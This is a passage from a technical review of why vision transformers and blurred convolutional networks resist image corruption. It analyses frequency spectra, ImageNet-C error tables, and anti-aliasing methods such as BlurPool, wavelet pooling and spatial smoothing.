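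Park and Kim's second measurement, the variance of the feature map across positions, does not depend on the mean. It equals the combined power of all nonzero frequencies. They found that attention layers in ViT tend to reduce it while convolutions and feed-forward layers increase it. PiT and Swin behaved the same way except in Swin's third stage, where attention kept the variance down at the beginning but not at the end. A layer can also reduce variance by scaling all its values down. Because scaling does not change Δ and a growing mean does not change the variance, smoothing is the simplest explanation when both measures fall across a layer.

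Smoothing seems to be strongest in the last layer. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* reports that patch tokens in ViT-B/16 keep their local information until that layer, which mixes them almost as average pooling would. The trained classifier, applied without retraining to individual patch tokens after the last layer, averaged 75.75% accuracy across patches, against 84.20% for the intact network. The network still reached 78.61% when the class token was kept separate from the patches in layers 1 to 11 and connected only in the last layer. ResNet-50 also ends with a uniform average over the whole grid, so the heaviest averaging in this ViT has a close counterpart in the convolutional network. If smoothing explains a difference in robustness between them, it would have to be the milder smoothing in the ViT's earlier layers.

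Park and Kim trained ViT and ResNet from scratch on ImageNet with the same recipe, so the comparison between them is unusually fair on training. The recipe, modelled on DeiT's, used 300 epochs, the AdamW optimiser, and strong augmentation including RandAugment (random image transformations), mixup (blending two images) and CutMix (pasting part of one image into another). For PiT and Swin they used published ImageNet weights. The larger limitation is that the spectra come from clean images. A layer can smooth the content of a photograph and still pass on much of the noise, or do the opposite. Measuring how well each layer protects against corruption would require running a clean and a corrupted copy of each image through the network and taking the spectrum of the difference at every layer.

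### Noise confined to a frequency band

Shao and colleagues compared low- and high-frequency perturbations that an attacker had optimised. Park and Kim used the same filtering idea with random noise, which is closer to the noise in ImageNet-C. Given a clean image $x_0$, they generate random noise δ, take its Fourier transform, keep only the part within a chosen band, transform back and add the result to the image:

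$$x_{\text{noise}} = x_0 + \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(\delta)\odot M_f\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the mask $M_f$ is 1 inside a window 0.1π wide around frequency $f$ and 0 elsewhere. Repeating the test with the window at different frequencies gives a curve of lost accuracy against frequency.

Park and Kim trained ResNet and ViT with the same recipe, so augmentation and optimiser cannot explain the differences they found. ViT resisted the high-frequency noise that hurt ResNet, but was vulnerable to low-frequency noise. Park and Kim infer that attention layers draw information from low frequencies and convolutions from high ones. Their comparison is the best evidence in the group that architecture affects robustness to noise, but the networks differ in more than attention. For example, a ViT's patch embedding may remove much of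 the high-frequency noise before it reaches attention.

The formula does not equalise noise strength across frequency bands. If the mask is a ring in the two-dimensional spectrum, a ring of the same width covers more of the spectrum at higher frequencies and so lets more noise through. For independent pixel noise, a ring of width 0.1π contains about 1.6% of the energy when centred at 0.1π, 4.7% at 0.3π and 14% at 0.9π. If loss rises with frequency, part of the rise could therefore come from stronger noise. ViT and ResNet can still be compared at any one frequency, since both receive noise of the same strength.

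The ResNet curve also does not decline steadily towards high frequencies. In *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles*, Park and Kim report that ResNet-50 is fairly robust to noise between 0.6π and 0.8π, where a wave repeats roughly every three pixels, and particularly vulnerable near 0.3π, where it repeats every six or seven. They attribute this to the 3 × 3 kernels, which average out noise whose period is shorter than the kernel. A plain average of three neighbours is consistent with this explanation. It multiplies the amplitude of a wave by (1 + 2 cos ω)/3, which keeps 73% of the amplitude at 0.3π, 13% at 0.6π and 21% at 0.8π, and removes the wave entirely at 2π/3.

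The explanation is less convincing for the actual network. Trained kernels need not be averages, and a standard ResNet-50 shrinks the grid fourfold in each direction, through a 7 × 7 convolution and a pooling layer, before the first 3 × 3 convolution. On the smaller grid, a wave at 0.3π per pixel advances by 1.2π per point and a wave at 0.7π advances by 2.8π, so both alias to 0.8π. If the layers were linear, the 3 × 3 kernels would filter the weakest band and the robust one identically. The nonlinear steps complicate this, but the pattern more likely originates in the first layers of the network.

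A two-pixel mean applied to the image barely reduces noise at the weak spot near 0.3π. It keeps 89% of a wave's amplitude there and 45% at 0.7π, so it mostly removes noise that ResNet-50 already handles. Applied to the feature map of the first stage, where both waves appear at 0.8π, the same mean keeps only 31% of either. A blur inside the network can therefore reduce noise that an equally small blur on the pixels would mostly leave in place. Park and Kim found that adding spatial smoothing layers improved ResNet-50's resistance to high-frequency noise.

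The two Park and Kim papers trained ResNet-50 differently. The smoothing paper trained it for 90 epochs with stochastic gradient descent and only random crops and flips, so the dips and peaks in that network may not appear in the ResNet that the other paper trained with heavy augmentation and compared with ViT.

*Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* describes ViT-B as highly sensitive to high-frequency noise, but the frequencies it calls high lie in the lower third of Park and Kim's scale. It uses the Fourier heat map, a method from Yin and colleagues (2019) that adds a single wave of fixed strength to every image and records the error rate for each frequency. The map shows only the 63 × 63 frequencies nearest to zero, which for images 224 pixels wide reach 31 cycles per image, or about 0.28π in each direction. The result is therefore compatible with Park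 and Kim's finding that ViTs resist high-frequency noise. It also suggests that ViT-B has a weak region not far from the one in ResNet-50, but the heat maps include no ResNet, so they don't show which of the two is worse there.

### Accuracy on filtered images

Removing frequencies from clean images shows which parts of the spectrum a network depends on. The experimenter takes the Fourier transform of each test image, sets the chosen frequencies to zero, inverts the transform and measures accuracy on the filtered images. A low-pass filter leaves a blurred photograph, and a high-pass filter leaves mainly edges and texture.

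With this test, *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* compared ViT-B (82.0% accuracy on unfiltered ImageNet images) with ResNet-50 (79.8%) and ResNet-101 (81.6%). ViT-B was more accurate than both ResNets on low-pass filtered images and less accurate on high-pass filtered ones. A network that was simply better overall would have been more accurate on both. ViT-B is more than three times the size of ResNet-50, which could help on either kind of image but does not obviously explain why ViT-B did better on one and worse on the other.

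The printed definition of the filters keeps a frequency when the smaller of its horizontal and vertical distances from zero is within the limit. This selects a cross-shaped region, so a low-pass filter would let through fine stripes that are exactly horizontal or vertical. The formula may be a misprint for the larger of the two distances, which would give the usual square.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, filtered a set of 1,000 ImageNet-like images. The CNNs lost accuracy faster than the ViTs as the low-pass filter removed more, while the ViTs lost accuracy fastest under high-pass filtering. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* also reports that low-pass filtering hurts ResNets much more than ViTs. Three research groups agree on the direction of the effect, but they present it as curves rather than a measured gap that could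 be compared with a difference in mCE.

None of the three comparisons fully matched the training:

- *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* states that ViT-B and the ResNets had the same augmentations. In a later experiment, however, a ResNet-50 with the same 79.8% accuracy trained for 800 epochs under its own recipe, while ViT-B trained for 300.
- Benz and colleagues used ViTs that had pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection than the usual ImageNet training set. Their plain ResNets had seen only the smaller set.
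- *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* took its weights from several public repositories, without matching their recipes.

These mismatches matter because training alone can shift a network's frequency profile. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* trained ViT-B with one augmentation at a time. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 76.7% with plain training to 80.8% with CutMix, 79.9% with mixup and 78.8% with RandAugment. CutMix helped most on low-frequency content and least on high-frequency content, while RandAugment did the opposite. Pretraining on a larger dataset also improved the use of high frequencies, as did distillation, in which the network learns from another network's predictions. A CNN teacher raised ViT-B's accuracy from 82.0% to 83.6%, mostly through better performance on high frequencies, whereas a Swin teacher raised it only to 82.8%. All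 of these runs used the same architecture, including the softmax.

Benz and colleagues also tested MLP-Mixer, whose learned weights for mixing patches can be negative. Under filtering, it followed the trend of the CNNs rather than the ViTs. This counts against the patch embedding as the sole cause of the ViT profile and is what we would expect if softmax averaging were responsible. But the Mixers had no pretraining on the larger dataset, so the comparison changes both the mixing method and the pretraining.

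Four of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are blurs, which remove fine detail much as low-pass filtering does. A network that depends less on fine detail should lose less accuracy on them. Transformers could therefore outperform CNNs on the blur corruptions even if their attention layers remove no noise. This would help explain why their mCE advantage extends beyond the three noise types. The same reasoning weakens the prediction that a blurred CNN should gain little on blur corruptions, since a CNN trained with blur inside it may learn to depend less on fine detail.

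### The spectra of the ImageNet-C corruptions

A low-pass filter could plausibly counter Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, because these corruptions alter pixels independently. A filter that keeps only frequencies below π/2 in both directions removes about three quarters of the random change but keeps most of a photograph's energy, which lies in the remaining quarter of the spectrum.

Blurs such as defocus weaken an image's high frequencies more than its low ones, so they add nothing for a low-pass filter to remove. Brightening, fog and lower contrast act mainly on low frequencies. Brightening adds a nearly constant value to the image, a change at frequency 0 that every averaging filter preserves.

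The other corruptions have mixed frequency content. JPEG compression creates block edges that repeat every 8 pixels, so they have energy at multiples of π/4. Snow and frost combine broad changes in brightness with sharp-edged shapes. Elastic distortion moves pixels, so it changes the image most around edges.

With the corruption errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich published for ResNet-50, the groups contribute as follows to its mCE of about 77:

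| Effect on the spectrum | Corruptions | Points of ResNet-50's mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Adds energy at all frequencies, so mostly at high ones | Gaussian, shot and impulse noise | 16.3 |
| Removes high frequencies | Defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur | 21.5 |
| Changes mainly low frequencies | Fog, brightness, contrast | 12.9 |
| Mixed | Snow, frost, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | 26.1 |

The first group comes closest to the high-frequency noise in Park and Kim's test, but the match is loose. Independent pixel noise has about 22% of its energy between 0.6π and 0.8π, where their ResNet-50 was fairly robust, and only about 5% in a band around 0.3π, where it was least robust. Their finding that ViT is vulnerable to low-frequency noise would suggest a smaller transformer advantage, or none, on fog, brightness and contrast. That prediction is weak because these corruptions are not random noise.

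### Why the correlations leave attribution open

The measurements show that in most layers attention smooths the feature maps of clean images, and that ViTs tend to depend less on the high frequencies of the input. Both could be true even if something else causes the lower corruption error. A patch embedding that suppresses fine detail would give a ViT the same noise curve and filtered-image results, whatever its attention layers did afterwards. Augmentation or pretraining could teach a network to rely on broad shapes, which would change both its frequency profile and its corruption error.

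Even with matched training recipes, Park and Kim's ViT and ResNet differ in attention, patch embedding, grid size and normalisation, so a difference in their results cannot be attributed to any one of these. The layer-wise spectra isolate the attention layers but were not measured on corrupted images, and the band-noise curves test the whole network on corrupted images. These results therefore do not show that the pattern in the spectra produces the pattern in the noise curves.

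The account also implies that, among networks of similar accuracy, those that use high frequencies less should have a lower mCE. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* reports evidence for and against this. Swin-B is more accurate than ViT-B on high-pass filtered images and about as accurate on low-pass filtered ones. Its mCE is worse (51.7 against 46.4), as the account predicts. But adversarial training improved ViT-B's accuracy on high-frequency content and also lowered its mCE from 46.4 to 42.2. So a transformer can become more robust while making more use of high frequencies, and its frequency profile alone does not determine its corruption error.

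## Experiments with anti-aliased downsampling in convolutional networks

A CNN such as ResNet-50 downsamples five times between the image and the classifier, discarding grid points each time. This can cause aliasing unless a low-pass filter first removes patterns too fine for the smaller grid. Most researchers who added such filters wanted predictions to stay the same when an image shifts by a pixel. Several also evaluated their networks on ImageNet-C, so their work tests the protection premise, the claim that weakening high frequencies in feature maps limits the harm from corruption.

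### How blurring before pooling reduces aliasing

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) illustrates the problem with the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max-pooling with a window and stride of two (the window moves two positions at a time) keeps the larger value of each pair, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one position, every pair contains a 1 and the output is 1, 1, 1, 1.

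Max-pooling consists of two operations. The first takes the maximum at every position, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 if the row wraps around at the end. The second keeps every other value, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 1, 1, depending on where the selection starts. The problem here comes from discarding values, not from taking the maximum.

The repeating row 0, 1, 1, 1 is the sum of a constant 0.75, a wave at frequency π/2 with amplitude 0.5 and a wave at π with amplitude 0.25. Keeping every other point doubles each frequency. The wave at π/2 moves to π, the highest frequency the new grid can represent. The wave at π moves to 2π, where it completes a full cycle between neighbouring points and so looks constant. It adds −0.25 to every output for one starting point and +0.25 for the other, so the two outputs have means of 0.5 and 1.

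Zhang inserts a blur between taking the maxima and discarding points. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the row of maxima becomes 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, repeated. Discarding every other point then leaves either 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. Both outputs now have a mean of 0.75 because the blur removes the wave at π, but they still differ because it only halves the wave at π/2.

BlurPool is Zhang's name for the blur and the discarding of points combined. It changes the three common kinds of downsampling layer as follows:

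- **Max-pooling** becomes a maximum at every position, followed by BlurPool.
- **Strided convolution**, which skips positions as it slides, becomes a convolution at every position, then the usual ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), then BlurPool.
- **Average pooling** becomes BlurPool alone, since it already amounts to a box blur followed by discarding points.

Zhang left the first strided convolution unblurred in ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet-v2 and AlexNet (where it has a stride of four), because running it at every position of the full-size image would take too much computation. A blurred ResNet-50 therefore still goes from 224 × 224 to 112 × 112 points without a fixed filter, and the first blur comes at the max-pooling layer.

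In principle, a CNN could learn anti-aliasing filters itself, but Ribeiro and Schön (2021) found in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* that an image classifier capable of implementing them did not prevent aliasing in its intermediate layers. Zhang also made the blur weights trainable in a test on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10. Accuracy held steady, but the share of shifted image pairs that received the same label fell from 98.4% to 97.3% for the longest filter tested this way. Training for accuracy seems to do little to discourage aliasing.

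### What the blur filters remove

Zhang's three main filters have weights proportional to [1, 1], [1, 2, 1] and [1, 4, 6, 4, 1], applied along both rows and columns. Applying the first filter twice gives the second, and applying it four times gives the third. The first multiplies the amplitude of a wave of frequency ω by cos(ω/2), so the second multiplies it by cos²(ω/2) and the third by cos⁴(ω/2).

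The table shows how blurring affects independent noise of variance 1. The remaining variance is the sum of the squared weights, as for attention. For [1, 2, 1] this sum is (1 + 4 + 1)/16 = 0.375 in one direction and 0.375² ≈ 0.14 in two. The last column includes only noise with a frequency above π/2 in at least one direction, which aliases when downsampling halves the grid.

| Filter | Response | Amplitude kept at π/2 | Noise variance kept | Part that aliases |
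|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| [1, 1] | cos(ω/2) | 71% | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| [1, 2, 1] | cos²(ω/2) | 50% | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] | cos⁴(ω/2) | 25% | 0.07 | 0.002 |

For this kind of noise, preventing aliasing and averaging out noise are largely the same thing. Of the 0.86 in variance that [1, 2, 1] removes, 0.73 would otherwise have aliased. A perfect filter, which removes everything above π/2 and nothing below it, would leave a variance of 0.25. The two longer filters leave less only because they also weaken frequencies that the smaller grid could represent, including useful detail.

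One pass of the [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] filter reduces independent noise about as much as uniform attention over 13 tokens. It also acts on the frequencies where Park and Kim found ResNet-50 weakest. A wave at 0.3π per pixel advances by 0.6π per point on the 112 × 112 grid, where the filter keeps 12% of its amplitude. This calculation is only a rough guide because it ignores the nonlinear steps between the image and the filter.

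### Zhang's results

The blur improved ImageNet accuracy for all nine architectures Zhang tested, with all three filters. The gains ranged from 0.03 percentage points for AlexNet with the longest filter to 1.95 for ResNet-18 with [1, 2, 1]. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.16% to 76.81%, 76.83% and 77.04% with successively longer filters. For comparison, ResNet-101, which is twice as deep, is 1.2 points more accurate than ResNet-50. The gains surprised Zhang because a blur discards information, and Zhang suggested that the blur acts as regularisation (a constraint that helps a network generalise).

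The next table shows ResNet-50's results on ImageNet-C. All rows but the last are error rates in percent, averaged over the five severities and not divided by AlexNet's errors. The last row is the usual mCE.

| Corruption | No blur | [1, 1] | [1, 2, 1] | [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: Gaussian | 68.7 | 65.8 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| Noise: shot | 71.1 | 68.3 | 66.1 | 66.4 |
| Noise: impulse | 74.0 | 70.5 | 69.2 | 69.9 |
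| Blur: defocus | 61.4 | 60.0 | 58.4 | 60.3 |
| Blur: glass | 73.4 | 72.1 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Blur: motion | 61.4 | 62.2 | 60.7 | 61.6 |
| Blur: zoom | 63.9 | 64.0 | 61.6 | 61.3 |
| Weather: snow | 67.8 | 68.0 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| Weather: frost | 62.1 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 59.8 |
| Weather: fog | 54.6 | 55.0 | 54.4 | 51.8 |
| Weather: brightness | 32.0 | 32.1 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| Digital: contrast | 61.3 | 60.3 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
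| Digital: elastic | 55.2 | 55.6 | 55.3 | 55.3 |
| Digital: pixelation | 55.2 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 50.8 |
| Digital: JPEG | 46.3 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 42.8 |
| Mean raw error | 60.6 | 59.5 | 58.4 | 58.1 |
| mCE | 76.4 | 75.2 | 73.7 | 73.4 |

The best filter lowers mCE by 3.0 points. With the [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] filter, average error falls most on noise corruptions, as the low-pass account predicts. It falls by 4.4 percentage points on noise, compared with 2.7 on digital corruptions, 1.6 on weather and 1.4 on blur. Error on clean images falls by only 0.9 points, so a general improvement in accuracy would not explain the noise result, though it could explain much of the gains on blur and weather.

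The gain on noise is still modest, with blurring lowering the error from 71% to 67%. Noise also accounts for less of the total improvement as the filter gets stronger, falling from 60% with [1, 1] to 44% with [1, 2, 1] and 36% with [1, 4, 6, 4, 1]. The rest comes from corruptions on which low-pass filtering should have little or no effect. For example, the error on fog, a mostly low-frequency change, barely moves with the two shorter filters but drops by 2.8 points with the longest.

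The longest filter gives its largest relative improvements on pixelation and JPEG compression, at about 8% each. Both corruptions create block edges with high frequencies that can alias, so this is at least consistent with an aliasing explanation. However, the errors for [1, 1] and [1, 2, 1] on these two corruptions are identical to two decimal places. This looks like a copying mistake, so the results for the digital family with those two filters deserve less weight.

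### Placement and the missing baseline

Vasconcelos, Larochelle and colleagues (2020), in *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks*, asked which layers need a blur. A convolution with a large kernel can learn to filter, so they expected a fixed blur to help mainly where the network lacks that capacity. In ResNet-50 the clearest case is the shortcut at the start of a stage, which downsamples with a 1 × 1 convolution and can't filter because a single weight scales every frequency equally. The first convolution's 7 × 7 kernel is large enough to learn a low-pass filter. They also moved the blur from after the ReLU to before it, where the layer discards points, so that the high frequencies a ReLU creates remain available until the next downsampling.

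Clean accuracy followed this reasoning. A three-weight blur on the shortcuts raised it from 76.49% to 77.15%, while the same blur at the first convolution lowered it to 76.10%. Results on ImageNet-C were less clear-cut:

| Training | Where the blur goes | Clean error (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 epochs | Nowhere | 23.5 | 71.4 |
| 90 epochs | Shortcuts | 22.9 | 70.9 |
| 90 epochs | Max-pooling | 23.4 | 72.0 |
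| 90 epochs | Strided convolutions inside blocks | 23.2 | 71.6 |
| 90 epochs | All three | 22.5 | 70.0 |
| 180 epochs, RandAugment | Nowhere | 22.8 | 67.4 |
| 180 epochs, RandAugment | Shortcuts | 21.8 | 66.2 |
| 180 epochs, RandAugment | Shortcuts and max-pooling | 21.5 | 65.2 |
| 180 epochs, RandAugment | All three | 21.6 | 65.5 |

Blurring in all three places lowers mCE by 1.4 points without augmentation and by 1.9 with it. Blurring only at max-pooling or only in the block convolutions gives a slightly worse mCE than no blurring. For each setting, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured mCE only for the network with the median ImageNet accuracy of three training runs, so differences of half a point may be due to chance.

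The first row, their ResNet-50 retrained without blur, matters most for interpreting the others. It scores 71.4, which is 5.3 points better than the published 76.7 and 2.0 points better than Zhang's best blurred network. Retraining in a different code base improved the score more than blur did in either study. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Vasconcelos, Romijnders et al., 2021) reports the same blurred networks, but its 90-epoch comparisons list the published ResNet-50 instead of this baseline. A reader of those comparisons could easily credit blur with a 6.7-point improvement, when the improvement over the matched baseline is 1.4 points.

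Most of the 1.4-point drop in mCE could come from better classification in general. In Zhang's data, a raw error of 60.6% corresponds to an mCE of 76.4, so one point of mCE equals roughly 0.8 points of raw error. By that conversion, raw error fell by about 1.1 points on corrupted images, compared with 1.0 on clean images.

The gains were not concentrated on noise either. Without augmentation, the CE of each noise type fell by one point (69 to 68, 71 to 70 and 71 to 70). The largest change was on frost, from 69 to 62, although all the other placements left frost between 67 and 69. With RandAugment and blur in all three places, the noise CEs went from 60, 58 and 60 to 59, 58 and 61, so their total did not change. The whole improvement came from the other corruptions, with CE falling by a total of 11 points over the four blur types, 8 over weather and 9 over digital corruptions.

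RandAugment alone had already cut the noise CEs from about 71 to about 59, which may have left little for blur to improve. That would fit with Zhang's larger noise gain, which started from a weaker baseline. The result is still awkward for the low-pass account, because in the network most comparable to a heavily augmented transformer, the benefit of blur appears on corruptions other than noise.

With RandAugment and all three blurs, replacing ReLU with Swish, a smoother activation function, lowered the mCE further, to 64.9, compared with 66.9 for Swish and RandAugment without blur. In EfficientNet-B0, a CNN whose strided layers already have 3 × 3 kernels, blur raised clean accuracy by at most 0.25 points. This small effect is consistent with the argument about capacity.

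### Filters that adapt to content or depth

A fixed blur smooths a sharp edge and a patch of noise in the same way. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*, instead predict a separate small filter for each position and each of eight channel groups. A convolution computes the filter weights from the feature map, and a softmax normalises them. The layer therefore works much like self-attention with a tiny window, except that the weights do not come from matching queries with keys.

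The learned filters blur busy regions such as foliage more than smooth backgrounds. In ResNet-101, learned 3 × 3 filters raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.7% to 79.0%, compared with 78.4% for a fixed 3 × 3 blur. On frames from ImageNet VID, a video dataset that the network had not trained on, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 69.9%, compared with 68.8% for the fixed blur. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the module adds trainable layers, so part of the gain may come from extra capacity.

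Hossain, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function*, vary the blur with depth instead. They found that feature maps in deeper layers have more high-frequency energy, so they make each downsampling layer blur more than the one before. The filters are 3 × 3 Gaussians whose widths the network learns. Their standard deviations initially range from 0.5 in the first layer to 2.5 in the fifth. With these values, the first filter keeps 57% of a wave at frequency π along one direction, while the fifth is almost a plain average of nine points. Much of the filtering therefore happens deep in the network, after many layers have processed the noise.

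They also replace ReLU with a function that flattens out and caps large values. They describe this function as having a built-in low-pass filter, but it acts on each value separately, so it cannot average over positions.

Their ImageNet-C comparison uses ResNet-101 and 17 corruption types, adding speckle noise and Gaussian blur to the usual 15. The paper calls its average error "mCE", but the errors are raw, not divided by AlexNet's. The baseline's average error is 61.08%. The table lists reductions in error in percentage points, so a negative value means a worse result. The content-adaptive method appears to be that of Zou and colleagues, and the next subsection covers the wavelet method.

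| Method | Clean images | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All 17 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlurPool, [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] | 0.0 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Content-adaptive blur | 2.0 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Wavelet pooling | 0.8 | 2.4 | −1.2 | −1.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Depth-adaptive blur and new activation | 4.1 | 7.8 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

The BlurPool row closely matches Zhang's results for ResNet-50, with gains of about 4.5 points on noise and 1.5 to 2.6 points on the other families. This match is the best evidence that the noise gain is real. Clean error did not change here, so the gain cannot come from better classification in general.

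Content-adaptive filters, whose weights depend on the input like those in attention, outperform BlurPool on clean images and digital corruptions but not on noise. However, a 3 × 3 window is a poor approximation of attention over a whole image.

The depth-adaptive method has the largest gains, but it also reduces error on clean images by 4.1 points. Averaged over the 17 corruption types, its error on corrupted images fell by 4.7 points, only 0.6 more than on clean ones. For BlurPool, that difference is 2.6 points. The combination of depth-adaptive blur and the new activation function therefore mostly makes the network more accurate, with little extra resistance to corruption. Hossain and colleagues tested the blur on ImageNet-C only with the new activation function, so its own contribution is unclear.

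The size of the clean gain also calls for caution, since it is more than seven times what Zhang found for ResNet-101 with the longest filter. The unblurred network's clean accuracy is 77.37% in the main comparison and 76.37% in the ablation study. Its shift consistency scores also differ by exactly one point, and together these differences suggest an error in one of the two tables.

### Wavelet and Fourier pooling

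In *WaveCNet*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2021) replace downsampling with a discrete wavelet transform, which splits each feature map into a half-size low-frequency version and three half-size maps of horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. They pass on only the low-frequency version because they expect most of the noise to be in the detail. They report better noise robustness on ImageNet-C than the original networks had, as does the earlier conference paper, *Wavelet Integrated CNNs for Noise-Robust Image Classification* (2020). They also found that putting the transform inside the network worked significantly better than wavelet denoising of the input image.

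Li and colleagues contrast their filters, which come from wavelet theory, with Zhang's, which they call ad hoc. But several of the wavelets have low-pass filters identical or close to Zhang's. Apart from constant factors, the filter is [1, 1] for the Haar wavelet, [1, 2, 1] for Cohen (2,2), and [1, 3, 3, 1] for Cohen (3,3). The response of the last, cos³(ω/2), lies between those of Zhang's two longer filters.

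Hossain and colleagues used the Cohen (3,3) version for the wavelet row in their table. It reduced error on noise by 2.4 points, about half of BlurPool's reduction, and increased error on blur and weather. If the filter's frequency response alone determined robustness, the two methods should have scored about the same. The gap may arise because WaveCNet replaces max-pooling with the wavelet transform, while BlurPool keeps the maximum and blurs its output. It could also come from differences in training, which a single comparison cannot rule out.

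*Frequency Pooling* (2021) points out that none of these short filters removes aliasing completely. It instead takes the Fourier transform of the feature map, deletes every frequency the smaller grid cannot represent, and transforms back. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) applies the same idea to adversarial training, in which a network trains on images that an attack has altered. With a fast one-step attack, such training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of resistance to stronger attacks. The paper finds that this collapse coincides with increased aliasing, and that pooling without aliasing prevents the overfitting.

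In one dimension, the filter for a sharp frequency cutoff has a central weight of 0.5, followed on each side by about 0.32, 0, −0.11 and further weights that shrink slowly. The negative weights produce ripples beside sharp edges, so *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) proposes a version designed to avoid both ripples and aliasing. Self-attention could not implement the sharp cutoff, because softmax weights are never negative.

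*Fix your downsampling ASAP!* also argues that blurred networks still alias enough to suffer catastrophic overfitting, much as unblurred ones do. This supports the view that aliasing makes networks fragile under attack. It is weaker evidence about ImageNet-C, because an attacker can concentrate a perturbation on the frequencies that alias, while random noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies.

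### Less aliasing or less noise

Zhang's three filters offer a partial test of whether the gains come from less aliasing or from averaging out noise. Going from [1, 2, 1] to [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] halves the variance of independent noise that survives one blur, from 0.14 to 0.07, but average error on the noise corruptions rises slightly, from 66.4% to 66.9%. The longer filter should have done better if lower noise variance were all that mattered. Little further improvement would be expected if aliasing were the main problem, because [1, 2, 1] already removes 97% of the noise that would alias. The result favours aliasing only weakly, since the longer filter also removes more useful detail, which could cancel a benefit from averaging.

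Blurring layers that do not discard points would be a better test, since those layers have no aliasing to prevent. Vasconcelos and colleagues did this in 2020 by adding a blur to every convolution. Accuracy on clean images fell from 76.5% to 73.9% with three-weight filters after each convolution, and to 61.5% with seven-weight filters both before and after. This suggests that a CNN cannot simply apply low-pass filtering throughout its depth, which is what a transformer does according to the low-pass account. However, these figures do not measure resistance to noise, which can improve even as clean accuracy falls.

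A blur also lets each output draw on a larger area of the image, which might improve accuracy by itself. To check this, they tried a variant that enlarges the area further by blurring and discarding points before the trainable convolution. At the first convolution and the max-pooling layer, accuracy fell below the baseline. For the strided convolutions inside blocks, it rose slightly, but by less than with an ordinary blur. The larger area is therefore unlikely to be the main source of the clean-accuracy gains.

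Less aliasing of the image's own edges and textures might explain the gains on blur, weather and digital corruptions. These images contain little or no added random noise, so neither less aliasing nor more averaging of noise explains the gains. Vasconcelos and colleagues looked for this effect in 2021 by dividing the spectrum into 16 bands and removing one band at a time from the test images. Their blurred ResNet-50 beat the baseline whichever band was missing, while the network trained with RandAugment beat it only when the lowest frequencies were missing. They conclude that aliasing damages features across the whole spectrum. But the blurred network was also 0.4 points more accurate on unfiltered images, and a slightly better classifier could show the same pattern even if aliasing played no special role.

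In Zhang's CIFAR-10 experiments, networks trained with blur also learned smoother convolution kernels throughout, and longer blur filters made the kernels smoother still, so the fixed blur is only part of the low-pass filtering in the trained network. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a blur placed after a convolution also smooths the gradients that train that convolution, which may be why that position worked best.

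Park and Kim also blur before downsampling, in their spatial smoothing layers, but argue that anti-aliasing does not cause the gains. A direct test would be to train two networks with equally strong blurs, one with the blur just before the layers that discard points and the other with it elsewhere, and compare their errors on each ImageNet-C noise type with those of an unblurred network trained the same way.

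## Experiments with spatial smoothing layers in convolutional networks

Park and Kim's spatial smoothing layer blurs feature maps before downsampling, as BlurPool does, but first limits how large the feature values can get. They credit its gains to ensembling and easier training, not to less aliasing. If they are right, a blurred CNN could become more robust for reasons that have little to do with filtering noise out of a test image.

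### The layer and its parameters

For a feature map $z$, the layer computes

$$\text{Smooth}(z) = \text{Blur}(\text{Prob}(z)), \qquad \text{Prob}(z) = \text{ReLU}\big(\tau \tanh(z/\tau)\big)$$

The function $\tau\tanh(z/\tau)$ leaves small values almost unchanged and flattens out at $\tau$, and the ReLU then sets negative values to zero. With the default $\tau = 10$, an input of 1 stays at about 1.0, 10 becomes 7.6 and 40 becomes 9.99. The blur replaces each point with the mean of a 2 × 2 block and moves one position at a time, so only the downsampling layer that follows discards points.

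The limit matters most when one value is far larger than its neighbours. If three points in a block have value 1 and the fourth has value 40, a plain mean gives 10.75, while spatial smoothing gives 3.25. The layer has no trainable weights. Other blurs fit the same formula, including the [1, 2, 1] and [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] filters that Zhang used.

### Why a blur might act like an ensemble

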